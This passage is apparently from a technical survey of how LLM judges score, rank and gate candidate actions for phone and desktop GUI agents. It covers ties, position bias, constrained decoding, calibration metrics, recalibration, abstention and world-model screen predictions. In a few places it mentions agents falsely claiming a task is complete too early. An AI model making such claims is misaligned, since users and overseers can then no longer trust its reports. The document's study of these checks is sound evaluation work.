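A single number from 0 to 100 avoids this reversal because a higher number always means a better action. Xiong and colleagues use one for their standard judge. They formally describe its output as an estimate of the probability of future success, but they prompt the judge to compare the action with its own preferred action. A score of 80 is therefore not a probability of 80%, though the scores can still be used to choose the best candidate.

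Models tend to write round numbers, so candidates often tie or nearly tie even on a scale with 101 values. Luo and colleagues found that the top two scores differed by 0.1 or less in over 70% of tasks, and they took this as a sign that both actions were likely to be optimal. The small gaps could equally come from the rounding. A judge that gives 0.8 or 0.9 to every action it rates favorably will produce small gaps whether or not the second action is any good.

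To address this, they add a call that compares the two highest-scoring actions directly, making four calls for three candidates. Unlike the first prompt, the prompt for this call includes the proposer's rationale for each action and omits the predicted screens. It also includes hints, one of which is that another scroll down is more likely to be right if the agent has been scrolling down repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues instruct their judge to do nearly the opposite and reject a repeated action when the screen has barely changed. Where most steps end in a near-tie, hints like these may decide many of the agent's actions.

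With the full system, the share of correct steps rose from 46.0% to 50.2% for one agent and from 43.1% to 49.2% for another. It is unknown how much of that gain came from the final comparison, because Luo and colleagues removed or varied parts of the world model and the number of steps it predicted, but did not run the system without the comparison.

More candidates make ties more likely. If a judge writes confidences in steps of 0.1, there are only ten positive scores, so at least two of sixteen valid actions must tie. Xu and colleagues found that text predictions stopped helping as the number of candidates grew, and attributed this to predictions that were hard to tell apart. Coarse scores can't fully explain this, because accuracy with predictions rendered from code kept improving up to sixteen candidates, and the judges for both kinds of prediction use a scale from 0 to 1.

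Some ties are correct because the candidates are the same action. In one example from Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B proposed three clicks on the same element and described them as choosing the first, second and third color. A program should merge such duplicates before scoring. Otherwise the judge may give the same click three different scores because the descriptions differ.

When two actions tie for the highest score, the usual function for finding a maximum returns the first one in the list, so the agent executes whichever action the proposer listed first. A program with access to token probabilities can often break the tie by averaging the scores the judge might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the judge gives both actions 80. If it had a 0.6 probability of writing 80 and a 0.4 probability of writing 90 for the first action, that action's average is 84. If it had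 a probability of 1 of writing 80 for the second, that action's average is 80.

### Ranking the candidates together

The side-by-side ranking that Nguyen and colleagues use needs only one prompt per step, so the history, tutorial and recent screenshots appear once instead of three times. Direct comparison may also make the judgement easier, because the judge can look for what separates "Repeat" from "Save", which here is that the weekdays are not yet set.

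A ranking leaves no ties, but it discards the strength of the preference. The order "Save, wait, go back" looks the same whether "Save" was excellent or just the least bad of the three. A program can't use the ranking to block an action unless the judge can also reject all the actions.

Order effects are the main risk. The proposer in this system writes all three candidates in a single call, and the first is probably often the one it would have chosen on its own. If the program keeps that order and the judge favours whichever candidate comes first, the judge will tend to confirm the proposer's choice regardless of merit, and the agent will behave much as it would without a judge.

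Older evidence from chatbots shows that position bias can be large. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had models compare pairs of deliberately similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on 65% of the pairs, and most of its inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. Current judges may well be more consistent, and candidate actions usually differ more than those answers did, but order could still sway verdicts on near-ties, where little else separates the candidates.

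The standard remedy is to repeat the ranking with the candidates in different positions and average the results. Three calls can put each of three candidates in each position once, and six cover every possible order. Either way, the ranking loses its cost advantage. Luo and colleagues have a smaller version of this problem in their final comparison of "Action 1" with "Action 2". If the higher scorer always came first, a bias toward the first position would repeat the earlier result.

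Separate calls have no order effects, but they may apply different standards to different candidates.

*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a judge that compares candidates side by side. The prompt lists the agent's last six actions and three candidates, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with the question of which candidate best advances the goal. The program reads the model's raw scores for the three number tokens instead of waiting for a written answer, so a single call gives every candidate a graded score. When converted to probabilities, these scores add up to 1 even if every candidate is poor, so, like a ranking, they can't show that all three should be rejected. A preference for a particular number, such as 0, would also distort the scores, just as a preference for a position would.

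### The probability of one token

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UI-Genie*, train a judge that answers "correct" or "incorrect" with a single token. They introduce two special tokens for the purpose, a plus marker and a minus marker, and train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to produce the right one for each action. For good actions A⁺ and bad actions A⁻, training minimises

L = −Σ log P(plus | goal, screen, history, A⁺) − Σ log P(minus | goal, screen, history, A⁻)

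Dedicated markers prevent a model from splitting its probability between variants of an ordinary word, such as "yes" and "Yes", which are usually separate tokens.

Before a model writes a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The usual way to turn two labels into a graded score is to compare their logits z:

s = P(plus) / (P(plus) + P(minus)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₊ − z₋))

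If the plus marker's logit leads by 2 for "Repeat" and by 1 for "Save", the scores are 0.88 and 0.73, and the agent taps "Repeat". The judge would write the plus marker in both cases, so a program that used only the written token would score the two actions equally. The finer score requires no extra model computation, because the model computes the logits anyway.

*UI-Genie* needs such distinctions when it explores an app. At each step, the agent generates ten candidate actions, and the system keeps the five resulting paths with the highest cumulative reward. If every reward were exactly 0 or 1, seven of the ten candidates at the first step might score 1, and the system would have to drop two of them arbitrarily.

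Xiao and colleagues also use the same format to judge outcomes. They treat "task completed" as another action the agent can propose, so if the agent claims too early that the alarm is ready, the judge can reject the claim with a minus marker, just as it would reject a bad tap.

A page at FriendliAI, a company that hosts models, includes scoring code for an independent adaptation of this judge. The code has the model generate only its most probable next token, then returns 1.0 for the plus marker, 0.0 for the minus marker and 0.5 for anything else. An action that barely passes therefore gets the same score as one that passes with near-certainty. This is adequate for filtering data but poor for choosing among candidates, since several may score 1.0. The code also presents the action as the model's own previous reply and then asks whether "the agent's action above" was correct. This carries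 the same risk of leniency as telling a judge that it picked the action.

A judge that answers in one token can't write out its reasoning first. It has to connect "weekdays" with "Once" in a single pass, and it leaves no explanation to inspect.

### A trained scoring layer

A scoring layer dispenses with the written answer altogether. The model processes the prompt as usual, and a small added layer converts its final internal state h, a list of numbers, into one score:

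s = w · h + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and usually adjusts the model itself too. The training data can be actions labelled good or bad, or pairs in which one action is better than the other. With pairs, a common loss is −log σ(s_better − s_worse), where σ converts a difference of logits into a probability, as in the formula for the plus and minus markers. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. The scores can therefore rank actions, but a threshold for blocking them has no fixed meaning until someone sets it using labelled examples.

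A score computed from the model's internals is a continuous number, so it needs no parsing and exact ties are rare. This method requires access to those internals and training data. A developer who uses a commercial model through an API often has to rely on written answers, or on token probabilities where the provider returns them.

Judging many more candidates becomes practical when the judge writes only a short answer or none at all. *Advancing Mobile GUI Agents* (2025) describes V-Droid, an agent in which a rule-based program lists the possible actions on the current screen and adds some defaults, such as actions not visible there. Each candidate goes into its own prompt, a fine-tuned model scores the prompts in a batch, and the agent executes the highest-scoring action. On the alarm page, "Repeat" would always be on the list because it is a visible control, whereas a proposer that samples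 three actions can miss it.

This approach raises the best performance a judge can achieve, but it makes the judge's task harder. Xu and colleagues report that screens in AITZ, a dataset of phone tasks, have about 35 elements on average. If a judge gave 35 candidates signed confidences in steps of 0.1, ties would be unavoidable, because there are only 21 possible scores from −1 to 1.

### When the program cannot read the answer

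A program can fail to read a judge's written answer, however good the answer is. Xu and colleagues ask for JSON, a text format that puts a field name before each value. In their full-text and changes-only prompts, the instructions call the field for the label "Judgment", but the template, which the judge must follow exactly, spells it "Judgement". A program that looks for only one spelling will miss the other. Their HTML prompt uses "Judgment" in both places.

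The prompt in *ViMo* has the same mismatch, and its template also omits the quotation marks that JSON requires around field names. A judge that follows the template exactly therefore produces an answer that a strict parser rejects.

The damage depends on what the program does when it can't find "Judgment". If it treats the missing label as "invalid", an action that the judge called valid at 0.9 scores −0.9, another that it called valid at 0.6 scores −0.6, and the agent executes the weaker one. No error message appears, so the developer may blame the judge. The results of Xu and colleagues make a constant failure of this kind unlikely. With the changes-only prompt, Gemini 3 Flash's success on AndroidWorld rose from 50.6% to 66.6%, which would be hard to explain if the program had reversed the judge's preferences. Occasional failures would be much harder to detect from results like these.

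A program can handle an unreadable answer in several ways, each with a drawback:

- It can ask again. This costs another call, and an identical prompt may produce the same faulty answer if the model always writes its most probable token.
- It can discard the candidate, which may have been the right one.
- It can execute the proposer's first choice, which amounts to having no judge at that step.
- It can assign a neutral score.

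FriendliAI's code gives an unreadable answer a score of 0.5, which ranks it above a clear "wrong" and below a clear "correct". This is reasonable for selecting actions but less safe for blocking them. Qian's threshold catches only scores below 0.5, so an action that scored exactly 0.5 would stand without any verdict on it.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents most of these failures while the judge is still writing. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the permitted answers. At every position, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid answer, sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest:

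P′(t) = P(t) / Σ P(u), summed over the permitted tokens u

The model then chooses among the permitted tokens as usual. If the schema names the field "Judgment", the judge cannot write "Judgement", and after the field name it can write only "valid" or "invalid". The answer will always parse unless it stops early at its length limit.

The guarantee covers only the form of the answer. Suppose the judge can't make out the small print beside "Repeat" and, without a constraint, would write "unclear" with probability 0.90, "valid" with 0.06 and "invalid" with 0.04. If the schema permits only the last two, their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, and the program records an ordinary verdict with no sign that the judge couldn't tell. A third option in the schema, such as "cannot tell", would preserve that information. The constraint also doesn't ensure that the label agrees with the reason, or settle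 whether the confidence measures certainty or progress.

### Strict formats and the place of the reason

A strict format might also make the verdict worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that models were less accurate on reasoning problems when restricted to a format than when answering in free text. Classification tasks did not consistently show this loss, and a strict format sometimes helped. Part of the loss on reasoning problems came from the order of the fields. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always gave the answer before the reason, so it answered without reasoning first.

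Dottxt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding, replied later that year in *Say What You Mean*. It argued that the prompts for the restricted condition had been weaker. When it repeated three of the reasoning tasks with better-matched prompts, accuracy was slightly higher with the constraint than without it. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but its objection to the prompts is sound. The dispute suggests that what a format lets a model write matters more than whether a program enforces the format.

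Both tests used text problems and models from 2024, so they are only indirect evidence about judging taps on a screen. A verdict on "Save" resembles classification because it has two possible labels, but it also requires reasoning because the judge has to work out that the days are still unset. The judging prompts from Luo and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues all put the reason before the label, which seems the safer order for a general model.

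When the judge writes its reason before its verdict, the token probability of the verdict becomes less useful as a score. Once the judge has written that "Save" would store an alarm for only one day, the word "invalid" is nearly certain to follow, even if "valid" and "invalid" were about equally likely beforehand. The probability then mostly measures how well the label agrees with the reason. To get a graded score after written reasoning, a program has to use a confidence rating that the judge outputs, or generate several separate reasons and count how often each label follows.

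## Whether a judge's confidence can be trusted

When a judge approves "Save" with a confidence of 0.9, nine in ten such verdicts may be right, or only six in ten. A developer can't tell which from the answer alone and has to collect many verdicts, compare them with known correct answers and count how often the judge was right at each level of confidence.

### Measuring calibration

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its verdicts that prove right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

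ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over the bins b

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total number. Suppose a judge gives 150 verdicts at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 0.6 | 0 |

ECE = (100/150) × 0.2 + (50/150) × 0 ≈ 0.13

All of the error comes from overconfidence at 0.9.

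A low ECE does not make the confidence useful. If the judge had given every verdict a confidence of 0.67, its ECE would be almost zero, because 100 of the 150 verdicts are right, but the confidence would not help anyone find the 50 wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The judge in the table reaches only 0.55.

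The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that the score combines calibration with how well the confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones. The judge in the table has a Brier score of 0.247. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 would bring its ECE to zero, but its Brier score would fall only to 0.220 and its AUROC would stay at 0.55.

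### Which decisions need calibrated values

An overconfident judge can still choose the best candidate, because it only has to rank the candidates correctly. But overconfidence can cause errors when a decision compares a score with a fixed threshold, since an inflated score can pass when it shouldn't.

Take the decision to ask a human. If an action is right with probability p, a wrong action costs C and an interruption costs c, asking is cheaper when

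(1 − p) × C > c, which means p < 1 − c/C

If a wrong payment is 20 times as bad as an interruption, the agent should ask the user whenever the judge's confidence that the payment is correct is below 0.95. But if only 75% of the judge's verdicts at 0.95 are right, one in four payments the agent sends at that confidence will be wrong, instead of the one in twenty the rule was meant to allow.

A threshold for blocking an action, or for flagging it after execution, can be misleading if the judge was trained on a different mix of good and bad actions than it sees in use. Qian's critic flags executed actions for a possible retry when it gives them a success probability below 0.5. Its training data had about 1.6 bad examples for every good one. Suppose the critic is calibrated on that mixture, and the agent's real actions succeed 80% of the time. The odds of success are then 4 to 1 in use, compared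 with 1 to 1.6 in training, so they are 6.4 times higher. A score of 0.5 would correspond to a real success rate of about 86%, so the threshold would flag many actions that had worked. This calculation assumes that the good and bad examples in training otherwise resemble those in use, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

Some systems also use a threshold to decide whether to consult the judge. In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, the judge can override the proposer only when the proposer's confidence is below 0.95 in live tests, or below 1.0 on recorded steps. This saves computation, but the judge never checks the proposer's confident mistakes. In a live test, for example, a proposer that was 97% sure it should tap "Save" would do so without review. The judge also doesn't review decisions to finish or abandon the task, although false claims of completion are among the errors that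 most need checking.

### Stated confidence, token probability and agreement

A program can get a confidence value from a judge in three ways, and they fail differently.

Any judge model can state its confidence as a number in its answer, but the number is itself generated text, and some prompts leave unclear what it should measure. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that stated confidence was generally too high across the models it tested on JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges of text answers. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) cites similar findings for general models that read images. Training may be one cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward gives a correct answer the same reward at 51% confidence as at 99%, so it doesn't discourage overconfidence.

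The program can instead read the probability of the token that carries the verdict, but a high probability for the word "valid" does not mean the action is equally likely to be valid. A raw logit means even less by itself, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) scores each candidate action in a separate prompt and ranks the actions by the logit of the word "positive", which could be higher in one prompt without the word being more probable there. Comparing it with the logit for "negative" would remove that ambiguity.

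For clicks, the relevant tokens may be the coordinates. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) estimates a GUI agent's confidence from its uncertainty over the digits it writes, taking each digit's place into account. An error in the hundreds digit can move a click much farther than an error in the last digit. The estimate addresses whether the click will hit its target, but not whether the agent chose the right target, such as a "Save" button.

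Measuring a judge's confidence by agreement requires running it several times and counting the verdicts. In *LiteGUI* (2026), a verifier assesses each action three times, and the agent executes the action if at least two of the answers are "Yes". Three answers allow only four levels of support, from zero to three "Yes" answers. Repetition also doesn't reveal errors the model makes consistently. For example, a judge that always overlooks "Once" on the alarm page will approve "Save" all three times.

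In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, agreement among a judge's repeated answers overstated its accuracy for Llama models and understated it for Qwen 32B. Calibration was worst at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most probable token and repeated answers are nearly identical. For most models, it was best at about 0.7.

### Confidence in verdicts on finished desktop runs

*CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested how well judges' stated confidence matched the outcomes of whole runs on three desktop operating systems. Each judge saw only the user's instruction and a screenshot of the final screen, not the actions or earlier screens. It then gave a verdict of done or not done and a probability that the task was done. The benchmarks' own checks provided the correct answers.

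The five judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three small open models. All date from 2023 or 2024, so current judges may do considerably better. Each cell gives accuracy, then the Brier score.

| Judge | macOSWorld (macOS) | Windows Agent Arena (Windows) | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% / 0.058 | 71% / 0.091 | 77% / 0.074 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% / 0.063 | 75% / 0.099 | 79% / 0.081 |
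| InternVL-2-8B | 85% / 0.097 | 69% / 0.142 | 72% / 0.118 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% / 0.112 | 66% / 0.159 | 68% / 0.134 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% / 0.105 | 68% / 0.167 | 73% / 0.141 |

Every judge was least accurate on Windows and most accurate on macOS, with a difference of 14 to 20 points. Sumyk and Kosovan conclude that the two commercial models were better calibrated because their Brier scores were lower everywhere. Part of that advantage may come from higher accuracy, since the Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration. The study doesn't report ECE, which would measure calibration separately. Comparisons between judges of similar accuracy say more about calibration. On OSWorld, Qwen2-VL-7B was one point more accurate than InternVL-2-8B but had a clearly worse Brier score, so its probabilities were probably less reliable.

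Some of the Brier scores are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge outputs "done" whenever its probability is above 0.5. A verdict with a chance m of being wrong adds m(1 − m) to the expected Brier score. Since m is at most 0.5, m(1 − m) is at least m/2, so the overall expected score is at least half the error rate. GPT-4o was wrong on 29% of the Windows tasks, so if it were perfectly calibrated, its score should be at least 0.145, but the reported score is 0.091. Eight of the fifteen scores are below half the corresponding error rate.

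A judge that isn't perfectly calibrated could reach such a score, but only if it gave nearly all its wrong verdicts with a probability close to 0.5. For GPT-4o on Windows, the average confidence in wrong verdicts could have been no higher than about 0.56. Its confidence would then have separated right verdicts from wrong ones extremely well, which doesn't fit the other evidence on stated confidence. A cut-off other than 0.5 could also explain the score, since Sumyk and Kosovan don't state which one they used. The reported spreads of the Brier scores, from 0.003 to 0.012, are also much too small to be the variation between tasks that the paper defines, and may be standard errors instead. The Brier scores are therefore weak evidence that any of these judges was well calibrated.

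The accuracies may not carry over to other tasks either. An earlier study, *Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025), used the same five models to judge runs in 42 built-in macOS applications and checked their verdicts against human labels. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 73%, depending on the judge and the agent. GPT-4o scored between 61% and 69%, far below its 91% on macOSWorld. The tasks, agents and labels differed, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But a confidence scale calibrated on one test set would probably be badly wrong on the other.

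### What agreement between models adds

*CUAAudit* also measured how often pairs of judges agreed, using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed more than any other pair on macOS (0.76 on macOSWorld) and Linux (0.71 on OSWorld). Their κ on Windows Agent Arena was 0.66. The other pairs ranged from 0.54 to 0.69. Nine of the ten pairs agreed less on Windows than on macOS.

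Sumyk and Kosovan suggest treating disagreement between judges as a sign that a task is ambiguous or that the final screen lacks the necessary evidence. This is reasonable, but agreement seems to offer little reassurance. If the two commercial judges each marked about half of the Windows tasks "done", a κ of 0.66 means that they agreed on 83% of tasks. Given their error rates of 29% and 25%, both must have been wrong on about 18% of tasks. When they agreed, they would have been right about 78% of the time, only slightly more often than Claude alone.

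When the judges disagreed, Claude would have been right about 62% of the time. A developer could use disagreement to send the least certain sixth of cases to a person, but most of the shared errors would remain in the cases where the judges agreed.

### Which signals identify a useful override

Tang and colleagues ran a more direct test on single actions, checking whether any signal could distinguish useful overrides of the proposer from harmful ones. On their 3,000 recorded Android steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 scored up to three candidate actions using predicted next screens. An override was useful if it replaced a wrong action with one that matched the demonstration, and harmful if it did the reverse.

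Opus changed the selected action on 797 steps, and 366 of those changes affected whether the action matched. Accuracy rose by a net 2.5 points, which implies about 220 useful overrides and 146 harmful ones. Preventing all the harmful ones would have raised the gain to about 7 points, so a reliable warning signal would be valuable.

The table gives the AUROC for each signal, which is now the probability that the signal is higher for a useful override than for a harmful one. In cells with two numbers, the first uses the difference in the signal between the judge's choice and the proposer's first choice, and the second uses the signal for the judge's choice alone.

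| Signal | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted screen looks like the recorded next screen | 0.725 / 0.608 | 0.746 / 0.590 |
| Predicted page structure matches the recorded one | 0.711 / 0.530 | 0.671 / 0.547 |
| World model's likelihood | 0.562 / 0.597 | 0.541 / 0.587 |
| World model's confidence | 0.579 / 0.539 | 0.533 / 0.492 |
| Spread of the world model's confidence | 0.438 | 0.475 |
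| Proposer's confidence | 0.428 | 0.430 |
| Judge's score with its sign reversed | 0.430 | 0.458 |

The first two signals are unavailable when the agent must choose an action, because they require the screen that followed the demonstrated action. They also contain a hint about the answer, since a good prediction for the demonstrated action should resemble that screen. Even with that hint, the best signal reached only about 0.75.

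The world model's likelihood for the chosen action was the best signal available in time, scoring 0.59 to 0.60. Its confidence, measured as a difference between the two actions, scored 0.53 to 0.58. Neither signal is strong enough to veto actions reliably.

The AUROC values below 0.5 also carry some information. The proposer tended to be more confident when an override was harmful, so reversing its confidence signal gives an AUROC of about 0.57, comparable to the world model's signals. This lends some support to consulting a judge only when the proposer is unsure. The test may understate the proposer's signal, because the system had already kept the proposer's first choice on its most confident steps, and the proposer stated its confidence at only a few coarse levels.

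The judge's own score did no better. With the sign restored, it reached about 0.57 for Sonnet and 0.54 for Opus, and the interval for Opus included chance. A high score from either judge was therefore little evidence that its override would help.

### Recalibrating a judge

Given labelled examples, a developer can correct overconfidence without changing the judge. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every confidence c by one number T:

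c′ = σ(log(c / (1 − c)) / T)

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. A T above 1 moves every value toward 0.5. For the judge with 150 verdicts, a T of 2.6 turns 0.9 into 0.7, as it should. But it also turns 0.6 into 0.54, although those verdicts were already calibrated. The ECE falls from 0.13 to about 0.02. Platt scaling adds a constant to the log-odds as well as rescaling them, so it can fit both levels in this example. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases, but it needs more data to do so reliably.

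*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a single temperature, fitted to several benchmarks together, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a judge of text answers from 0.235–0.402 to 0.032–0.062 without changing its choices. Fitting a separate correction for each benchmark helped on some benchmarks but hurt on JudgeBench.

Temperature scaling fails when a judge's stated confidence is always high. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that MedGemma never gave a confidence below 0.90 when classifying tissue images. The log-odds of its stated confidence added up to more across its wrong answers than across its correct ones, so the fitted temperature rose to 200. This temperature turns 0.90 into 0.503 and leaves the other values almost as close to 0.5. GUI judges that give 0.8 or 0.9 for nearly every action could have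 the same problem on difficult screens.

Recalibration also can't improve how a judge's confidence ranks the cases, so it doesn't make the judge better at finding its mistakes. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to 22 combinations of model and task, and the order of the cases stayed the same in all of them. Recalibration helps a developer understand what each threshold means, but any set of cases that a threshold selects afterward could have been selected before with a different threshold.

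Training a judge on labelled actions can improve its calibration. Tang and colleagues trained a judge to rank candidate actions and to predict whether each one matches the demonstration. The second objective makes each score an estimate of the probability of a match, which ranking alone doesn't do. On AndroidControl, the judge had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.022 and a Brier score of 0.099. Removing the second objective worsened calibration and reduced task success on AndroidWorld by 6 points. The scores may be too low for good actions that the demonstrator didn't take, since those don't count as matches.

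Any correction depends on the examples used to fit it. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* recommends monitoring each application separately and recomputing the calibration set when conditions change. Such changes may have a large effect, since GPT-4o's accuracy fell 20 points between macOS and Windows.

### Leaving cases undecided

A judge that can abstain avoids some errors by leaving more cases to someone else. *OS-Themis* instructs the judge that checks individual steps to answer "uncertain" when an image is ambiguous, an element is off-screen or crucial evidence is missing, and to describe what proof would settle the matter. The judge therefore doesn't have to guess, but it must notice that something is missing.

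In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), the judge evaluates a whole run and gives a verdict with low, medium or high confidence. If the final screenshot and a summary of the actions leave it unsure, it can gather more evidence by inspecting earlier screenshots and then querying the system directly, for example to check a file's attributes.

In *LiteGUI*, by contrast, the agent always settles on an action. If the vote fails, the agent revises its proposal using the verifier's reasons. After three rounds without a majority, it executes the action with the most "Yes" votes, choosing the latest if there is a tie. The agent could therefore execute an action that received no "Yes" votes.

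A judge that abstains when unsure can leave a large share of cases undecided. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) reports clear figures from outside GUI work, where judges compared pairs of options for agents that build machine-learning programs. ForeCritic, a trained judge with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025, became much more accurate when it kept only its confident decisions, but Kev-9B, an overconfident judge, did not.

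| Decisions kept | Share kept | Left undecided | Accuracy of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForeCritic, confidence above 0.7 | 72.2% | 27.8% | 86.8% |
| ForeCritic, confidence above 0.9 | 38.3% | 61.7% | 95.2% |
| Kev-9B, its most confident | 22.7% | 77.3% | 63.5% |

Kev-9B had an average confidence of 0.89 but an accuracy of 54.5%. Temperature scaling corrected its expected calibration error (ECE), but even abstaining on three-quarters of cases would have raised its accuracy by only 9 points. A GUI agent that needed 95% accuracy from a judge like ForeCritic would have to refer more than 60% of decisions elsewhere, which may be acceptable for payments but not for every tap. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that abstention often fails when a model is most uncertain.

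*OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a phone agent to rate each of its own actions from 1 to 5. If the rating falls below a threshold, a human takes over the step. On the paper's own set of difficult tasks, the success rate rose to 88.2%, from 14.3% for the original agent. The higher figure presumably includes steps the agent handed over, so it measures the agent and the human together. The ratings used for training came from GPT-4o, which had also proposed its own action for each step. A rating of 5 therefore predicts that GPT-4o would rate the action highly, which is a useful substitute for correctness only where GPT-4o judges well.

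Conformal prediction is a more formal way to decide when to ask. On labelled steps, the developer finds a cut-off score that, say, 90% of correct actions exceed. On a new step, the system keeps every candidate above it. If only "Repeat" remains, the agent taps it, but if "Save" remains too, it asks. When the new steps resemble the labelled ones, a correct action that is among the candidates will score above the cut-off about 90% of the time. This does not mean that 90% of the actions the agent takes will be right, and the method can't help when the proposer supplied no correct action.

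Reliable confidence in single steps does not give reliable confidence in a whole run. If ten actions each have a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. In practice the errors are not independent, because one wrong tap changes every later screen. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that later steps may also differ from those used for calibration, and that standard conformal methods do not directly cover runs in which each step depends on the whole history.

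## Judging actions by predicted next screens

A judge that evaluates actions before execution must predict each action's result. Some systems give it a world model's prediction of the screen that would follow each candidate action. This could let an agent foresee a bad result, such as a deleted file, without causing it. Three studies from 2026 measured how much this helps. Those that better separated the prediction from the judge found smaller benefits.

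### Propose, predict, judge, execute

At each step, a system of this kind does four things:

1. The proposer offers K candidate actions, usually three.
2. The world model W takes the current screen *o* and each candidate aₖ, and predicts the next screen: ôₖ = W(o, aₖ).
3. The judge scores each candidate together with its prediction: sₖ = J(g, h, o, aₖ, ôₖ).
4. The agent executes the candidate with the highest score, and the cycle starts again from the real new screen.

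Some systems predict more than one step ahead. The proposer picks a follow-up action on the predicted screen, the world model predicts the screen that would result, and the judge receives the whole predicted sequence.

On the alarm page, a good world model would predict that "Repeat" opens a list of seven days, "Save" opens a list of alarms and waiting leaves the page unchanged. A capable judge could probably guess all three from the labels, and a prediction helps only if it contains something the judge would have missed. Suppose the world model had learned that this clock app shows "Tomorrow only" under an alarm that doesn't repeat. Its prediction for "Save" would then include that text, and the judge could see that saving now would be a mistake because the alarm isn't set to repeat.

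But the world model gets the same screen as the judge, so its prediction contains no new observation of the app. Anything useful in the prediction comes from the world model's training, and it helps little if the judge can already predict how such apps behave.

### Four ways to present a future screen

Xu and colleagues trained world models for phones in four formats. Lengths are average outputs in tokens.

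| Format | What the judge receives | Length | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes-only text | What appears, disappears or opens | 122 | Fits badly when the whole page changes |
| Full text | A description of the next page | 368 | Buries the details that matter |
| Rendered code | A picture drawn from predicted HTML | 5,361 | No photographs; unfinished code may draw nothing |
| Diffusion image | A picture generated directly | – | Garbled text; about 90 seconds per prediction |

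A Gemini model rated the text predictions from 1 to 5. For accuracy, the 8-billion-parameter world model scored 4.3 when it described only the changes and 2.7 when it described the full screen. On a separate benchmark for images, rendered code scored 85 out of 100 overall, compared with 63 for diffusion. The rendered pages still tended to be simplified copies. In one example, the world model dropped the "Lap" button from a stopwatch and moved the remaining buttons to the middle.

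These ratings turned out to be a poor guide to how much each format helped an agent.

### Large gains for one agent, losses for another

Xu and colleagues tested three of the formats on the 116 live tasks of AndroidWorld. Each proposer offered three candidate actions per step, and Gemini 3 Flash judged them all. Most of the agents ran in M3A, a simple framework that reacts to each screen, and one ran in Mobile-Agent-v3.5, which adds more planning and reflection. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

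| Proposer (framework) | Agent alone | Changes-only text | Full text | Rendered code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (M3A) | 40.1 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (M3A) | 50.9 | 53.2 | 52.2 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (M3A) | 50.6 | 66.6 | 67.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (M3A) | 56.0 | 63.8 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (Mobile-Agent-v3.5) | 57.2 | 55.2 | 51.9 | 51.1 |

With text predictions, Gemini 3 Flash gained 16 to 17 points and GPT-5.4 gained 4 to 8. The Qwen models gained little. In the stronger framework, every format made Qwen3-VL-8B worse, by two to seven tasks out of 116. Xu and colleagues report no error bars, so the two-task loss could easily be chance, but Gemini's gain is too large to dismiss as chance.

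It is unclear how much of the 16-point gain comes from the predictions, because the "agent alone" column also has fewer candidates and no judge. Xu and colleagues read the judge's written reasons and found that Gemini 3 Flash often had a more accurate idea of the next screen than the world model did, and disregarded the bad prediction in those cases. The same judge might therefore have achieved much of the gain without the predictions. A simple experiment that could test this, giving the same judge the same three candidates but no predictions, is missing.

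Tasks took Gemini about 3.4 times as long with changes-only text as without a judge, and more than nine times as long with rendered code.

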